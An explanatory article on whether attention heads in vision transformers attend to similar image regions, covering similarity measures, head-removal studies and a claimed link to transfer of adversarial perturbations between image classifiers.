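# Do attention heads in vision transformers attend to the same image regions, and does that help adversarial attacks?

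## What are attention heads, and why would an attacker care whether they agree?

A vision transformer is a neural network that classifies an image by cutting it into small squares and mixing information between them through a mechanism called attention. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design, which stays as close as possible to the machine-translation transformer from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). Every layer runs attention several times in parallel, and each parallel unit is called an attention head. A head computes weights that determine how much each square contributes to every other, and researchers can draw those weights over the image as a heat map. Some researchers report that many heads in the same network produce similar maps.

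Small, deliberately chosen changes to the pixels can make vision transformers, like other image classifiers, give wrong labels. Changes computed on one network often fool a different one. A research group proposed in 2025 that this transfer is linked to agreement between attention heads, because heads that attend to the same regions of an image would direct an attack at evidence that other networks use too.

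### From pixels to a label

ViT-B/16, for example, is the "Base" model and divides an image into squares 16 pixels on a side. An image of height H and width W contains HW/P² squares of side P, so a 224 by 224 image gives 224 × 224 / 16² = 196 squares, in a 14 by 14 grid. Each square holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which a learned linear projection turns into a vector of 768 numbers called a patch token. The model adds a learned position embedding to mark the square's place in the grid, and puts one extra token, the CLS token, at the front of the sequence.

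The 197 tokens then pass through 12 layers. Each layer has an attention block with 12 heads, followed by a small feed-forward network that processes each token separately. The model therefore has 144 heads in all. Both blocks add their output to the vectors they receive. After the last layer, a classifier uses only the CLS token's vector.

Only attention carries information between tokens, so a patch can influence the label only if attention in some layer moves information from it towards the CLS token. This is why people often start with attention maps when they want to know which parts of an image a vision transformer uses, and why the maps might matter to an attacker.

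### What one head computes

A head has three learned matrices of its own. Multiplying the 197 token vectors by them gives three shorter vectors per token, each 64 numbers wide in ViT-B/16: a query, a key and a value. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and d = 64, the head's output is

$$\text{head} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

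The product QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of tokens. The score is high when one token's query matches the other's key. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. For each token, the head then uses these weights to average all the value vectors.

Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a useful range. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push softmax into regions where its gradient nearly vanishes. They point out that if the components of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. For d = 64, the scores would typically be around 8 in size without the division.

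The attention map is the table of weights that softmax produces. It has 197 rows and 197 columns, or 38,809 weights for one head on one image. The heat maps in papers usually show only the row in which the CLS token is the query, laid out as a 14 by 14 picture. Two heads can agree in that row and differ in the other 196, so whether heads count as "similar" depends on which part of the map the researcher compared and with what formula.

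The layer places the outputs of its 12 heads side by side, which restores the width of 12 × 64 = 768, and multiplies the result by an output matrix:

$$\text{MultiHead} = [\text{head}_1;\, \text{head}_2;\, \dots;\, \text{head}_{12}]\, W_O$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, rewrote this step in a form that is easier to reason about. Cut the output matrix into 12 blocks, one per head, and the joining and projecting amount to a plain sum. Writing Z for the incoming tokens, A for a head's attention map and V, O for its value and output matrices,

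$$\text{MultiHead} = \sum_{h=1}^{12} A_h \, Z \, W_V^h W_O^h$$

The map A sets which tokens a head draws on. The product of the value and output matrices sets what the head takes from those tokens and where in the 768-wide vector it writes the result. Elhage and colleagues, who worked on language models, stress that the two are completely separable, and the algebra is the same for images. Two heads with identical maps may therefore pass on quite different information from the same patches, such as something about colour from one head and something about texture from the other.

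Attention weights can also mislead because value vectors differ in length. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives an example in which a weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 20 contributes 2.0 to the sum, twice as much as a weight of 1.0 on a vector of length 1. It also reports that in the language model GPT-2, tokens with low attention weights can have much longer value vectors. For this reason, *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes measuring the length of the weighted, transformed vector instead of the weight alone. Both results come from text models, so the size of this imbalance in vision transformers would have to be measured separately. Still, similar attention maps are evidence that two heads draw from the same image regions, but only weak evidence that they perform the same function.

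The use of 12 heads instead of one follows Vaswani and colleagues, who wanted the model to attend to different kinds of information at different positions, which the averaging in a single head inhibits. Agreement among heads would therefore be a little surprising, although the formula allows it. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image each head's attention reaches on average in a larger model with 16 heads per layer, and found clear variety. In the lowest layers, some heads already covered most of the image while others stayed close to the query patch, and the reach grew with depth. But average reach doesn't show whether heads attend to the same regions, since heads with a long reach could all settle on one object or scatter over the background.

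### Adversarial examples and how researchers score them

An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier that had labelled it correctly now gets it wrong. The difference between the altered image and the original is the perturbation. In most of the literature on transfer between models, attackers may change each pixel value by at most 16/255. Images store each colour value on a scale from 0 to 255, so a value of 128 may end anywhere between 112 and 144. This is only about 6 percent of the scale, but the attacker can change each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image separately, which leaves a great deal of freedom.

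In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute exactly how each pixel affects the loss, the number that training reduces and the attacker wants to increase. Attackers usually lack this access to commercial systems. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on an available model, the surrogate, without querying the victim model, and then tries the finished image on the victim. Transferability is how well this works.

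The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial images that the tested model misclassifies. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review of more than a hundred transfer attacks, write it for a set 𝒜 of adversarial images as

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{x^{adv} \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbb{1}\big(f(x^{adv}) \neq y\big)$$

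where f is the tested model, y the true label, and the indicator counts 1 for each error.

The formula counts every error, including those the model would have made on the clean image. A victim that mislabels 20 percent of clean images would therefore start at roughly 20 percent without any attack. Some researchers avoid this by using only images that all their models classify correctly. Otherwise, it is still fair to compare two attacks on the same victim and the same images, but a comparison between victims partly reflects how accurate each one was on clean images.

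### The momentum attack

Most transfer attacks on vision transformers build on the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM). Dong, Liao and colleagues introduced it in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) and won both attack tracks of a 2017 competition with it. The algorithm starts from the clean image and a running total of zero, then repeats three steps, normally ten times.

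1. Feed the current image to the surrogate and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
2. Divide that gradient by the sum of its absolute values, so that every round counts at the same scale, and add it to the running total after multiplying the old total by a decay factor μ.
3. Move each pixel value by a fixed small amount, up or down according to the sign of the running total at that pixel.

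In symbols, with J for the loss and α for the step size:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x_t, y)\rVert_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

The standard step is 1.6/255, so ten steps cannot exceed the limit of 16/255. With the standard decay factor of 1, the running total is the sum of all normalised gradients so far.

The running total is meant to improve transfer, as a comparison with two older methods shows. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one large step along the sign of the gradient, and its iterative version (I-FGSM) takes many small steps without a running total. The table gives success rates in percent for all three methods, first from Dong and colleagues and then from Wang and colleagues. The surrogates are both convolutional networks, Inception-v3 for Dong and ResNet-50 for Wang.

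| Attack | Inception-v3 on itself | Inception-v3 to Inception-v4 | ResNet-50 on itself | ResNet-50 to ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3 | 28.2 | 49.2 | 11.9 |
| I-FGSM | 100.0 | 22.8 | 99.6 | 7.5 |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0 | 48.8 | 99.9 | 14.5 |

Plain iteration nearly always fools the surrogate but transfers worse than a single step. Dong and colleagues describe this as overfitting, because the perturbation comes to exploit errors specific to the surrogate. They attribute transfer to different models learning similar decision boundaries around an image. In their explanation, the running total keeps the search moving in a steadier direction, which carries it past errors that other models don't share. They did observe steadier directions. They also mention the possibility that steady steps add up to a larger overall change within the same per-pixel limit, and that the extra size helps.

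The explanation doesn't mention attention, since all the models in that study were convolutional, but it is also useful for thinking about transformers. Anything that makes a surrogate's gradient vary from round to round may improve transfer by preventing overfitting, whether or not it reveals how the surrogate works internally.

### What the shared-region claim asserts

When the surrogate is a vision transformer, the gradient in step 1 runs backwards through all 144 heads. The perturbation might then exploit quirks of particular heads that a victim with different heads, or none, would not share. This is less of a concern if the heads all draw on the same part of the image, because a perturbation aimed at that part should harm the predictions of any model that relies on it.

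Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment that shuffles attention maps among heads during the attack in *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They conclude that different heads learn similar visually robust regions, and that this helps in making transferable perturbations. They suggest that such perturbations exploit information shared by redundant heads rather than relying on specific heads.

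Liu and colleagues start with MI-FGSM at its standard settings and run it on 1,000 random images from ImageNet, the usual benchmark of labelled photographs. With ViT-B/16 as surrogate, the unmodified attack succeeded on 97.4 percent of images against ViT-B/16 itself and on 39.4 to 58.4 percent against seven other models. The average they report, 54.1 percent, includes the surrogate; the average over the seven victims alone is 47.9 percent. The victims with the highest rates were VGG-16 and MobileNetV2, two convolutional networks without attention heads, and the transformer-based PiT-B was almost as hard to fool as ResNet-50. Some of that ordering may come from differences in clean accuracy, since they do not mention excluding images that the victims already misclassified. But a perturbation made on a model with attention heads can fool a victim that has none, and if heads matter to transfer,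 they must do so through the surrogate's gradient.

The claim joins together three matters of fact that can come apart.

Liu and colleagues state that many heads have similar attention maps, often with overlapping regions, but do not measure the similarity. How similar the maps are may depend on the layer and on how they are compared. Similarity between maps is also different from functional redundancy, which means that a network loses little accuracy when some heads are removed, because a network may not need a head even if that head's map is unlike any other.

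For a region to be "visually robust" in a sense that helps against other models, it should be the salient region, the part of the image that carries the evidence for the label. It therefore matters whether the shared parts of the maps fall on the object. Heads could also agree on a patch of empty background that draws attention from everywhere. Such agreement would raise any similarity score but wouldn't give the attacker anything that a ResNet also uses.

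The attack may not depend on the heads having similar maps or on those maps being centred on the object. Even if both are true, the perturbation could change the label by altering the value vectors, or by disrupting a few heads whose failure is enough to change it. A modification that shuffles heads could also improve transfer only because it varies the gradient, much as momentum improves transfer in networks without attention heads.

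## How is the similarity of two heads measured?

Researchers call attention heads redundant in four senses. Two heads may have similar attention maps, or they may have similar outputs, which also depend on the value vectors. Researchers who want smaller networks often mean functional redundancy, where removing a head hardly reduces accuracy. Finally, two heads may cover the same object region, meaning that both put much of their weight on the patches that show the object. Liu and colleagues' explanation of transfer requires this last kind of redundancy, but most published similarity scores compare either attention maps or outputs.

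*The Principle of Diversity* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses the word even more widely, applying it also to patch tokens that have become alike and to weight matrices that a simpler matrix can approximate. Neither of these uses involves comparing one head with another.

### Comparing attention maps

The most common way to compare two heads' weights for the same query token is cosine similarity: multiply the two rows entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both vectors. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformer with Attention Map Hallucination and FFN Compaction*, average this over all N query tokens and all pairs of the H heads in a layer:

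$$S_{\text{layer}} = \frac{2}{H(H-1)}\sum_{h<h'}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\big(A_h[i,:],\,A_{h'}[i,:]\big)$$

A layer with 12 heads has 66 pairs. *EIT* (2022) extends the same average over every sample in the test set. The score lies between 0 and 1 because attention weights are never negative.

Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Redundancy in Attention with Reuse Transformers*, use total variation distance instead, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two rows. Their similarity is one minus the average distance:

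$$S(A, A') = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big|A[i,j]-A'[i,j]\big|$$

This score is the share of attention that the two heads place on the same tokens. A score of 0.90 means that 10 percent of one head's attention would have to move to match the other's.

For example, with an image of four patches and a single query, head A might have the weights (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), head B (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1), and head C (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7). A and B both favour patch 1, while C favours patch 4.

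| Pair of heads | Cosine | One minus total variation |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| A and C | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| A and C, with a shared fifth token | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| D and E, with faint opposite preferences | 0.98 | 0.90 |

For A and C, the cosine is 0.16 / 0.52 = 0.31. The total variation distance is (0.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.60, so the similarity is 1 − 0.60 = 0.40.

If a fifth token takes 0.6 of the attention in both heads, and the other weights are scaled by 0.4, A becomes (0.28, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04, 0.6) and C becomes (0.04, 0.04, 0.04, 0.28, 0.6). The similarity by total variation rises from 0.40 to 0.76, which is the shared 0.6 plus 0.4 times the old score. The cosine rises further, to 0.87, because it multiplies weights together and so large weights dominate it. The two heads still differ as much as before in how they divide the rest of their attention among the other four tokens.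 Real vision transformers can have tokens like the fifth one, known as attention sinks.

One remedy is to leave out the shared token and rescale the remaining weights to sum to one, which restores the scores of 0.31 and 0.40. But the researcher has to know which token to leave out. Another remedy is centering. *Low-Rank Key Value Attention* (2026) argues that uncentered comparisons of heads mix the structure that all heads share with the variation around it. It centers the matrices that produce the attention scores, but the principle also works for maps. Subtracting the average of the five-token versions of A, B and C from each of them removes the fifth token completely. A and B then have a cosine of 0.89, while A and C have one of −0.98. However, a centered score is relative to the other heads in the layer. It shows which heads lie on the same side of the average, but not whether the layer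 as a whole is uniform.

### Diffuse attention

A different problem is that heads that spread their attention widely tend to look alike, even if they rank the patches in opposite orders. Heads D and E in the table are an example. Suppose that before softmax, D gives the four patches scores of 0.1, −0.1, 0.1 and −0.1, and E gives them the opposite scores. Softmax turns these scores into weights of about 0.275 and 0.225, so both rows are nearly even, and D and E are as similar as A and B by either measure.

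This also affects what counts as a low similarity. Bhojanapalli and colleagues prove that two heads with random weights should produce quite different attention scores before softmax. If those scores are small, however, even random heads will have similar attention maps. A similarity of 0.8 is therefore more informative when reported alongside the similarity between heads in an untrained network, or between heads with equally diffuse maps.

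Squared differences have this weakness more severely. Chen and colleagues use the mean squared difference between maps as an alternative to cosine. For A and B, the squared differences add up to 0.02. In a row over 196 patches, one head might spread its attention evenly over the left half of the image and another over the right half. Each nonzero weight is then 1/98, and the squared differences still add up to 0.02, although the heads share no patches. Cosine and one minus total variation would both be zero here. Normalising the squared difference can help, but the result then depends on the normalisation chosen.

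Averaging over all tokens can also be misleading when the strongest few matter most. *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions* (Kong, Jang and Kwak, 2025) studies a language model that subtracts one attention map from another. The two maps looked similar overall by correlation, cosine distance and a measure of divergence, but they matched much less well on the 5 percent of tokens with the highest attention. Similar checks on images would show whether two heads agree on the patches they attend to most or only on the rest.

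### Finding a partner in another layer

Within a layer, researchers can average over all pairs of heads. Between layers this is less useful, because head 3 in one layer has no special relation to head 3 in the next. Bhojanapalli and colleagues therefore look for the best match. For head h in layer l, they compare its map with that of every head h′ in layer l′, average each comparison over T images, and keep the highest result:

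$$c_{(l,h),\,l'} = \max_{h'} \;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} S\big(A^{t}_{l,h},\,A^{t}_{l',h'}\big)$$

Taking the maximum instead of the average raises the score. If a head has a similarity of 0.4 with eleven heads in the next layer and 0.8 with the twelfth, the average is 0.43 and the maximum is 0.8. In their comparison of all pairs of layers, Bhojanapalli and colleagues also take the maximum over the source heads. Their vision transformer has 12 heads in every layer, so each value is the highest of 144 similarities. A high value is evidence that at least one head has a close counterpart, but not that most do, and it isn't comparable with a mean over all pairs within a layer.

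They average over images before taking the maximum over partners, so each head is matched with the same partner on every image. Suppose a head has two candidate partners, which score 0.9 and 0.3 on one image and 0.3 and 0.9 on another. Averaging first gives 0.6, while picking the best partner separately for each image would give 0.9.

A layer's mean similarity can be low even when some of its heads match. Xu and colleagues show a six-head layer in which two pairs of heads visibly match. If those pairs scored 1 and the other 13 pairs scored 0.4, the mean would be only 0.48, even though four of the six heads had a duplicate.

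### Comparing what the heads pass on

Heads with identical maps can produce entirely different outputs. Suppose two heads both have A's weights, (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). In the first head, patch 1 has the value vector (1, 0) and the other patches have (0, 0), so the output is (0.7, 0). In the second head, patch 1 has (0, 1) and the others again have (0, 0), so the output is (0, 0.7). The maps have a similarity of 1, but the outputs have a cosine of 0. Heads with dissimilar maps, such as A and C, can also produce identical outputs. If patches 1 and 4 have the value vector (1, 0) in both heads and the other two patches have (0, 0), both heads output (0.8, 0).

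Bhojanapalli and colleagues designed a network in which some heads copy their attention maps from an earlier layer but compute their own value vectors, so they can pass on new information from the same places.

The cosine between two heads' raw outputs is hard to interpret because each head has its own coordinate system. Rotating all of a head's value vectors and undoing the rotation in that head's block of the output matrix does not change what the network computes, but it changes the cosine between that head's raw output and another head's. *Low-Rank Key Value Attention* raises the same objection to comparing the query or key matrices of different heads directly. Computing the cosine after the output matrix avoids the problem, because each head's output is then a contribution to the same 768-wide vector.

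How similar two heads appear can depend heavily on what is compared. In *Multi-Head Attention with Disagreement Regularization*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2018) measured how far the heads of a translation model disagreed in their values, the positions they attended to and their outputs. On a scale with a maximum of 1, disagreement was 0.007 for positions and 0.881 for outputs. They concluded that almost all heads attend to the same positions and differ mainly in what they encode.

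Their formulas support this less firmly than the scores make it seem. The position score multiplies matching cells in two maps and adds up the products, without adjusting for how concentrated the maps are. Two heads that spread their attention evenly over a sentence have identical maps, yet the formula would give them a disagreement of about 0.37, far above 0.007. The output score also compares each head with itself, and these comparisons make up one eighth of the pairs in a model with eight heads. If the outputs of different heads had an average cosine of zero, the score would be e^(−1/8), or 0.88, almost exactly what Li and colleagues found. But heads that encode the same information could easily average zero if their coordinate systems were unrelated.

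Centered kernel alignment (CKA) avoids this difficulty by asking which examples a head treats alike. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for comparing layers and networks, and Kong and colleagues apply it to the outputs of individual heads. Put one head's outputs for n examples into a matrix X with n rows, do the same for the other head in Y, and subtract the mean from every column. The products K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ then show how similar each head's outputs are for every pair of examples, and CKA compares these two tables:

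$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\text{tr}(KL)}{\sqrt{\text{tr}(KK)\,\text{tr}(LL)}} = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the squared norm with subscript F is the sum of all its squared entries. This is the linear version, which Kornblith and colleagues use by default.

For example, suppose one head outputs (1, 0) for two pictures of cats and (−1, 0) for two pictures of dogs, while another outputs (0, 1) for the cats and (0, −1) for the dogs. The cosine between their outputs is zero on every picture, but their CKA is 1 because both heads separate cats from dogs in the same way. A third head that separated indoor from outdoor pictures, with one cat and one dog in each group, would have a CKA of 0 with each of the first two.

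Rotating a head's outputs or multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change CKA. Because scale doesn't matter, a head with a tiny effect on the network can get a perfect score when compared with one that has a large effect. The score depends most on the directions in which the outputs vary most, so it can miss small differences that the classifier uses. CKA also doesn't measure where heads attend, so of two heads with a perfect score, one might recognise a cat by its ears and the other by its tail.

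*Looking Inside LLMs* (2026) instead compares the heads of language models with canonical correlations, which measure how strongly the best-matching directions in two sets of outputs vary together. This method fits the paper's analogy with brain networks, and the paper doesn't claim that it is better than CKA in general. Kornblith and colleagues prove that if a measure stays the same under every invertible linear transformation, as canonical correlation does, it can't distinguish between representations that have at least as many independent dimensions as there are examples. For heads with 64-dimensional outputs, plain canonical correlation would therefore need more than 64 examples. *Looking Inside LLMs* eases this problem by first reducing the number of dimensions.

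### Removing heads and locating the object

Researchers test functional redundancy by switching heads off. *SHViT* (Yun and Ro, 2024) multiplies each head's output by 1 to keep the head or by 0 to remove it, before the layer joins the outputs. It does this in one layer at a time, leaving the others intact, and reports the highest accuracy reached. A small drop in accuracy therefore shows that the layer can do without some head, but not that every head is equally dispensable or that one could remove a head from every layer at once.

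Yun and Ro also report cosine similarities between heads, but it isn't clear what they compare. The caption of their results refers to attention maps, while the formula in their supplement uses a symbol they define as the head's output.

Similarity alone doesn't determine whether a head can be removed. A head whose attention map resembles no other may have an output so small that removing the head has little effect. If two heads have identical outputs, the layer adds both, so removing one halves their combined contribution, which later layers may depend on.

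Object coverage needs an extra piece of information, namely which patches show the object. Given that set of patches, O, a simple measure for one head and one query is the total weight inside it:

$$m_h = \sum_{j \in O} A_h[\text{CLS},\, j]$$

Similar attention maps are neither necessary nor sufficient for two heads to focus on the same object. In the example with four patches, suppose the object fills patches 1 and 4. Heads A and C both place 0.8 of their attention on it, although the cosine similarity of their maps is only 0.31. An attack on the whole object might exploit both heads despite this low score. If the object fills patches 2 and 3, heads A and B place only 0.2 and 0.3 of their attention on it, although their cosine similarity is 0.98.

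### The choice of rows and images

Xu et al. and Bhojanapalli et al. average similarity over every query token. In ViT-B/16, the CLS token accounts for only one of the 197 rows. If two heads had a similarity of 0.9 in every patch row and 0.3 in the CLS row, the average would still be 0.897, even though a heat map of the CLS row would show a clear difference.

Whether to include the patch rows depends on the layer. The classifier uses only the CLS token's final vector, so in the last layer the patch rows have no effect on the label and including them only adds noise. In earlier layers they do affect it, because they change the patch tokens that the CLS token later attends to. If the patch rows are included, treating the whole map as one long vector gives more weight to rows with concentrated attention than computing a cosine for each row and then averaging.

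Averaging over images also removes information about how similarity varies from image to image. Two heads with a similarity of 0.9 on half the images and 0.3 on the rest have the same average as two heads with a similarity of 0.6 on every image. An attacker perturbs one image at a time, so the spread could be as relevant as the mean.

The order of operations matters even more if someone averages the maps themselves. Suppose one head puts all its attention on patch 1 in the first image and on patch 4 in the second, while another head does the reverse. Their similarity is 0 on both images, but each head's average map is (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5), so the similarity of the averages is 1.

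## How similar are heads within a layer and from layer to layer?

In several small vision transformers, heads in the last few layers have very similar attention maps, while heads in the early and middle layers are much less alike. In plain ViTs, the cosine similarity between heads in the same layer is only about 0.5 when averaged over the whole network. Across layers, heads are most similar to those in neighbouring layers. Removing a head or replacing its map with another head's usually reduces accuracy only a little, even in some layers whose heads are not alike.

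### Heads in the same layer

The interest in redundant heads comes from research on language models. In 2019, *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig) and *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues) both showed that many heads can be removed from a trained model. This means that many heads are functionally redundant, but it doesn't show that their attention maps are similar.

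Yun and Ro measured both properties in the same vision transformer, DeiT-Tiny. It follows the ViT design with 12 layers, but its vectors are only 192 numbers wide and each layer has three heads. They also trained a version with six heads per layer, each half as wide, to have more heads to compare. They calculated the average cosine similarity between the heads of each layer on 128 ImageNet images. Then they switched off heads in one layer at a time, without retraining, and recorded the accuracy. The intact networks reach 72.14 percent accuracy with three heads and 72.95 percent with six. The table gives similarity in percent and accuracy losses in percentage points.

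| Layer | Similarity, 3 heads | Similarity, 6 heads | Loss with one of 3 removed | Loss with one of 6 removed | Loss with one of 3 kept | Loss with one of 6 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.5 | 63.9 | 0.81 | 0.15 | 1.71 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 35.5 | 57.7 | 0.95 | 0.18 | 2.60 | 2.21 |
| 3 | 18.4 | 34.8 | 1.51 | 0.27 | 4.50 | 4.63 |
| 4 | 39.2 | 33.8 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 2.65 | 4.51 |
| 5 | 53.2 | 46.2 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 1.22 | 2.40 |
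| 6 | 47.5 | 39.7 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 2.13 |
| 7 | 52.1 | 41.3 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 1.54 | 1.61 |
| 8 | 63.5 | 53.2 | 0.76 | 0.05 | 1.51 | 1.67 |
| 9 | 69.0 | 64.2 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 1.40 | 1.35 |
| 10 | 76.2 | 53.9 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 1.17 | 1.73 |
| 11 | 91.6 | 81.2 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.92 | 1.08 |
| 12 | 91.2 | 71.5 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.74 |

With three heads per layer, similarity between heads falls to 18.4 percent in layer 3, then rises to more than 91 percent in layers 11 and 12. It averages 78.3 percent in layers 8 to 12, compared with 42.2 percent in layers 1 to 7. With six heads, the difference is smaller (64.8 percent compared with 45.3 percent), and the heads in layer 1 are more alike than those in layers 8 and 10.

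The extra heads are not simply copies of the original three. If the six-head network had two copies of each original head, 3 of its 15 pairs would be identical and the other 12 would have the same average similarity as in the three-head network. In layer 12 that would give (3 × 100 + 12 × 91.2) / 15 = 93.0 percent, but the measured figure is 71.5 percent. Similarity was lower with six heads than with three in every layer from the fourth onwards. In layer 3, copying would give 34.7 percent, close to the measured 34.8 percent. An average can't show whether duplicates explain that match, and it may be a coincidence because the two networks were trained separately.

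Yun and Ro don't make clear whether they compare attention maps or head outputs, but the figures are so high that they probably describe maps. The raw outputs of different heads have unrelated coordinate systems, so their average cosine similarity should be near zero, and it is hard to see how it could reach 91 percent.

### Does similarity predict which heads are dispensable?

Yun and Ro don't calculate the correlation between the similarity of a layer's heads and the accuracy lost when only one head is kept, but we can calculate it from their figures. A correlation of −1 would mean that the loss falls in a straight line as similarity rises, and 0 would mean no linear relation. Across the 12 layers, the correlation is close to −0.8 in both networks, so layers with more similar heads tend to lose less accuracy when only one is kept.

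The link is weaker when only one head is removed. The correlation is −0.64 in the six-head network and −0.56 in the three-head network, where it weakens to −0.27 if layer 3 is left out. Some layers also go against the trend. Layer 6 of the three-head network has a similarity of only 47.5 percent, yet the network loses the least in both tests when heads are removed from that layer. Layer 10 has a similarity of 76.2 percent, but the network loses 0.76 points when one of its heads is removed, more than for layer 4, which has a similarity of 39.2 percent.

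All of these losses are best cases, because Yun and Ro report the highest accuracy among the possible choices of head. The smaller losses in the six-head network are partly to be expected, because each layer offers more heads to choose from and each head is narrower.

The kind of head that matters differs with depth. In the early layers, the heads that do best on their own tend to work like a convolution, combining each patch with its close neighbours. The heads whose removal matters least usually spread their attention more globally. The convolution-like heads may help explain the low similarity in these layers, because a head that attends to the patch on the left and one that attends to the patch on the right share little weight, although they do the same sort of job. Yun and Ro also found many redundant heads in the later layers and larger losses in the early ones when they tested a distilled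 DeiT-Small, which had been trained to learn from a convolutional network's predictions.

These results led to SHViT, a network with convolutions in its first stage and a single attention head per layer after that. One version reaches 77.4 percent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 77.7 percent with ordinary multi-head attention and 76.3 percent with no attention at all. Attention of any kind adds little here because the convolutions also carry information between patches. That leaves little for extra heads to improve, so the 0.3-point difference is weak evidence that they hardly matter.

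Single heads worked less well for object detection. A detector has to draw a box around each object, and Yun and Ro cite earlier work in which different heads locate different edges of the object. They found it vital to keep several heads in the first and later layers of the detector's two halves. When only the second to fourth layers had single heads, the standard detection score fell from 43.8 to 43.1. The number of heads a network needs may therefore depend on whether it has to name an object or find its outline.

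### Other designs

Xu and colleagues also used 128 ImageNet images. They compared the attention maps of heads within each layer and averaged the similarity over the whole network. DeiT-Small, which has six heads per layer, scores 0.50. NextViT-S, which mixes convolution and attention layers, scores 0.65, and PVTv2-b1 scores 0.73.

Averaging Yun and Ro's figures over all 12 layers in the same way gives 0.57 for DeiT-Tiny with three heads and 0.53 with six. The two studies agree fairly well on plain networks, which is another reason to think that Yun and Ro compared maps. Averaging over the whole network can hide large differences between layers. With three heads, the layers range from 0.18 to 0.92.

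PVTv2-b1's higher score could come from its smaller number of tokens rather than from heads that attend to more similar parts of the image. The network merges patches as it goes deeper and also shortens the list of tokens that each query can attend to. With fewer tokens available, two heads with concentrated attention are more likely to land on the same one. Merging patches can also hide differences, because two heads that would attend to neighbouring patches in DeiT may attend to a single merged patch in PVTv2.

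Xu and colleagues then tested whether a network needs to calculate all its attention maps from queries and keys. In their design, half the heads calculate attention scores this way. The other half derive theirs with less computation before softmax. A small convolution blends each patch's score with those of its neighbours, then a second operation mixes the results across heads. All heads keep their own value vectors. They compared this design with plain copying on PVTv2-b1, using Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller benchmark with 200 classes.

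| Source of half the attention maps | Accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Queries and keys, as usual | 69.3 |
| Plain copies of the other half | 68.8 |
| Convolution only | 69.4 |
| Mixing across heads only | 69.2 |
| Convolution, then mixing | 69.7 |

Copying lowers the score by half a point, so the network seems to benefit slightly from the differences between maps. Each figure is an average over the last ten rounds of a single training run. Averaging smooths out fluctuations within the run but doesn't account for variation from the random starting weights, so the gain of 0.4 points in the last row could be partly luck.

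In the networks with derived maps, the average similarity fell from 0.50 to 0.41 for DeiT-Small, from 0.65 to 0.60 for NextViT-S and from 0.73 to 0.70 for PVTv2-b1. This is surprising, because these networks calculate half of their maps entirely from the other half. A low cosine similarity is therefore poor evidence that heads select patches independently, since a blurred or recombined version of another head's map can score low against the original while depending on it completely.

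Chen and colleagues compared 11 families of vision transformers on 10,000 ImageNet training images. They present the similarities as graphs without exact values, so the ranking is more useful than the size of the differences. Three networks had less similar heads than the others: Swin, which computes attention inside small windows; Refiner, which adjusts attention maps with an operation like a convolution; and SAM-ViT, a ViT trained to favour weights that still work well after small changes. But Refiner and SAM-ViT have 78 and 83 million parameters, while most of the other networks have 19 to 27 million. Their lower similarity could come from their size instead of their design or training.

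The studies appear to conflict on Swin. Chen and colleagues call its heads diverse relative to other networks, but Yun and Ro describe the similarity between heads in its later stages as notably high. When Yun and Ro removed a head, accuracy rose slightly in some layers, and keeping only the best of 12 or 24 heads lowered accuracy by an average of 0.95 points. Both findings may be right. Chen and colleagues compare the normal version of Swin with other networks, while Yun and Ro look at the later stages of a Swin-T half as wide as normal, where there are many heads and each uses only a few numbers.

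Chen and colleagues also penalized similar attention maps during training. DeiT-Small's accuracy rose from 80.43 to 80.53 percent when they added this penalty to others that kept patch tokens from becoming alike. The small gain suggests that similarity between heads was not lowering the network's accuracy much.

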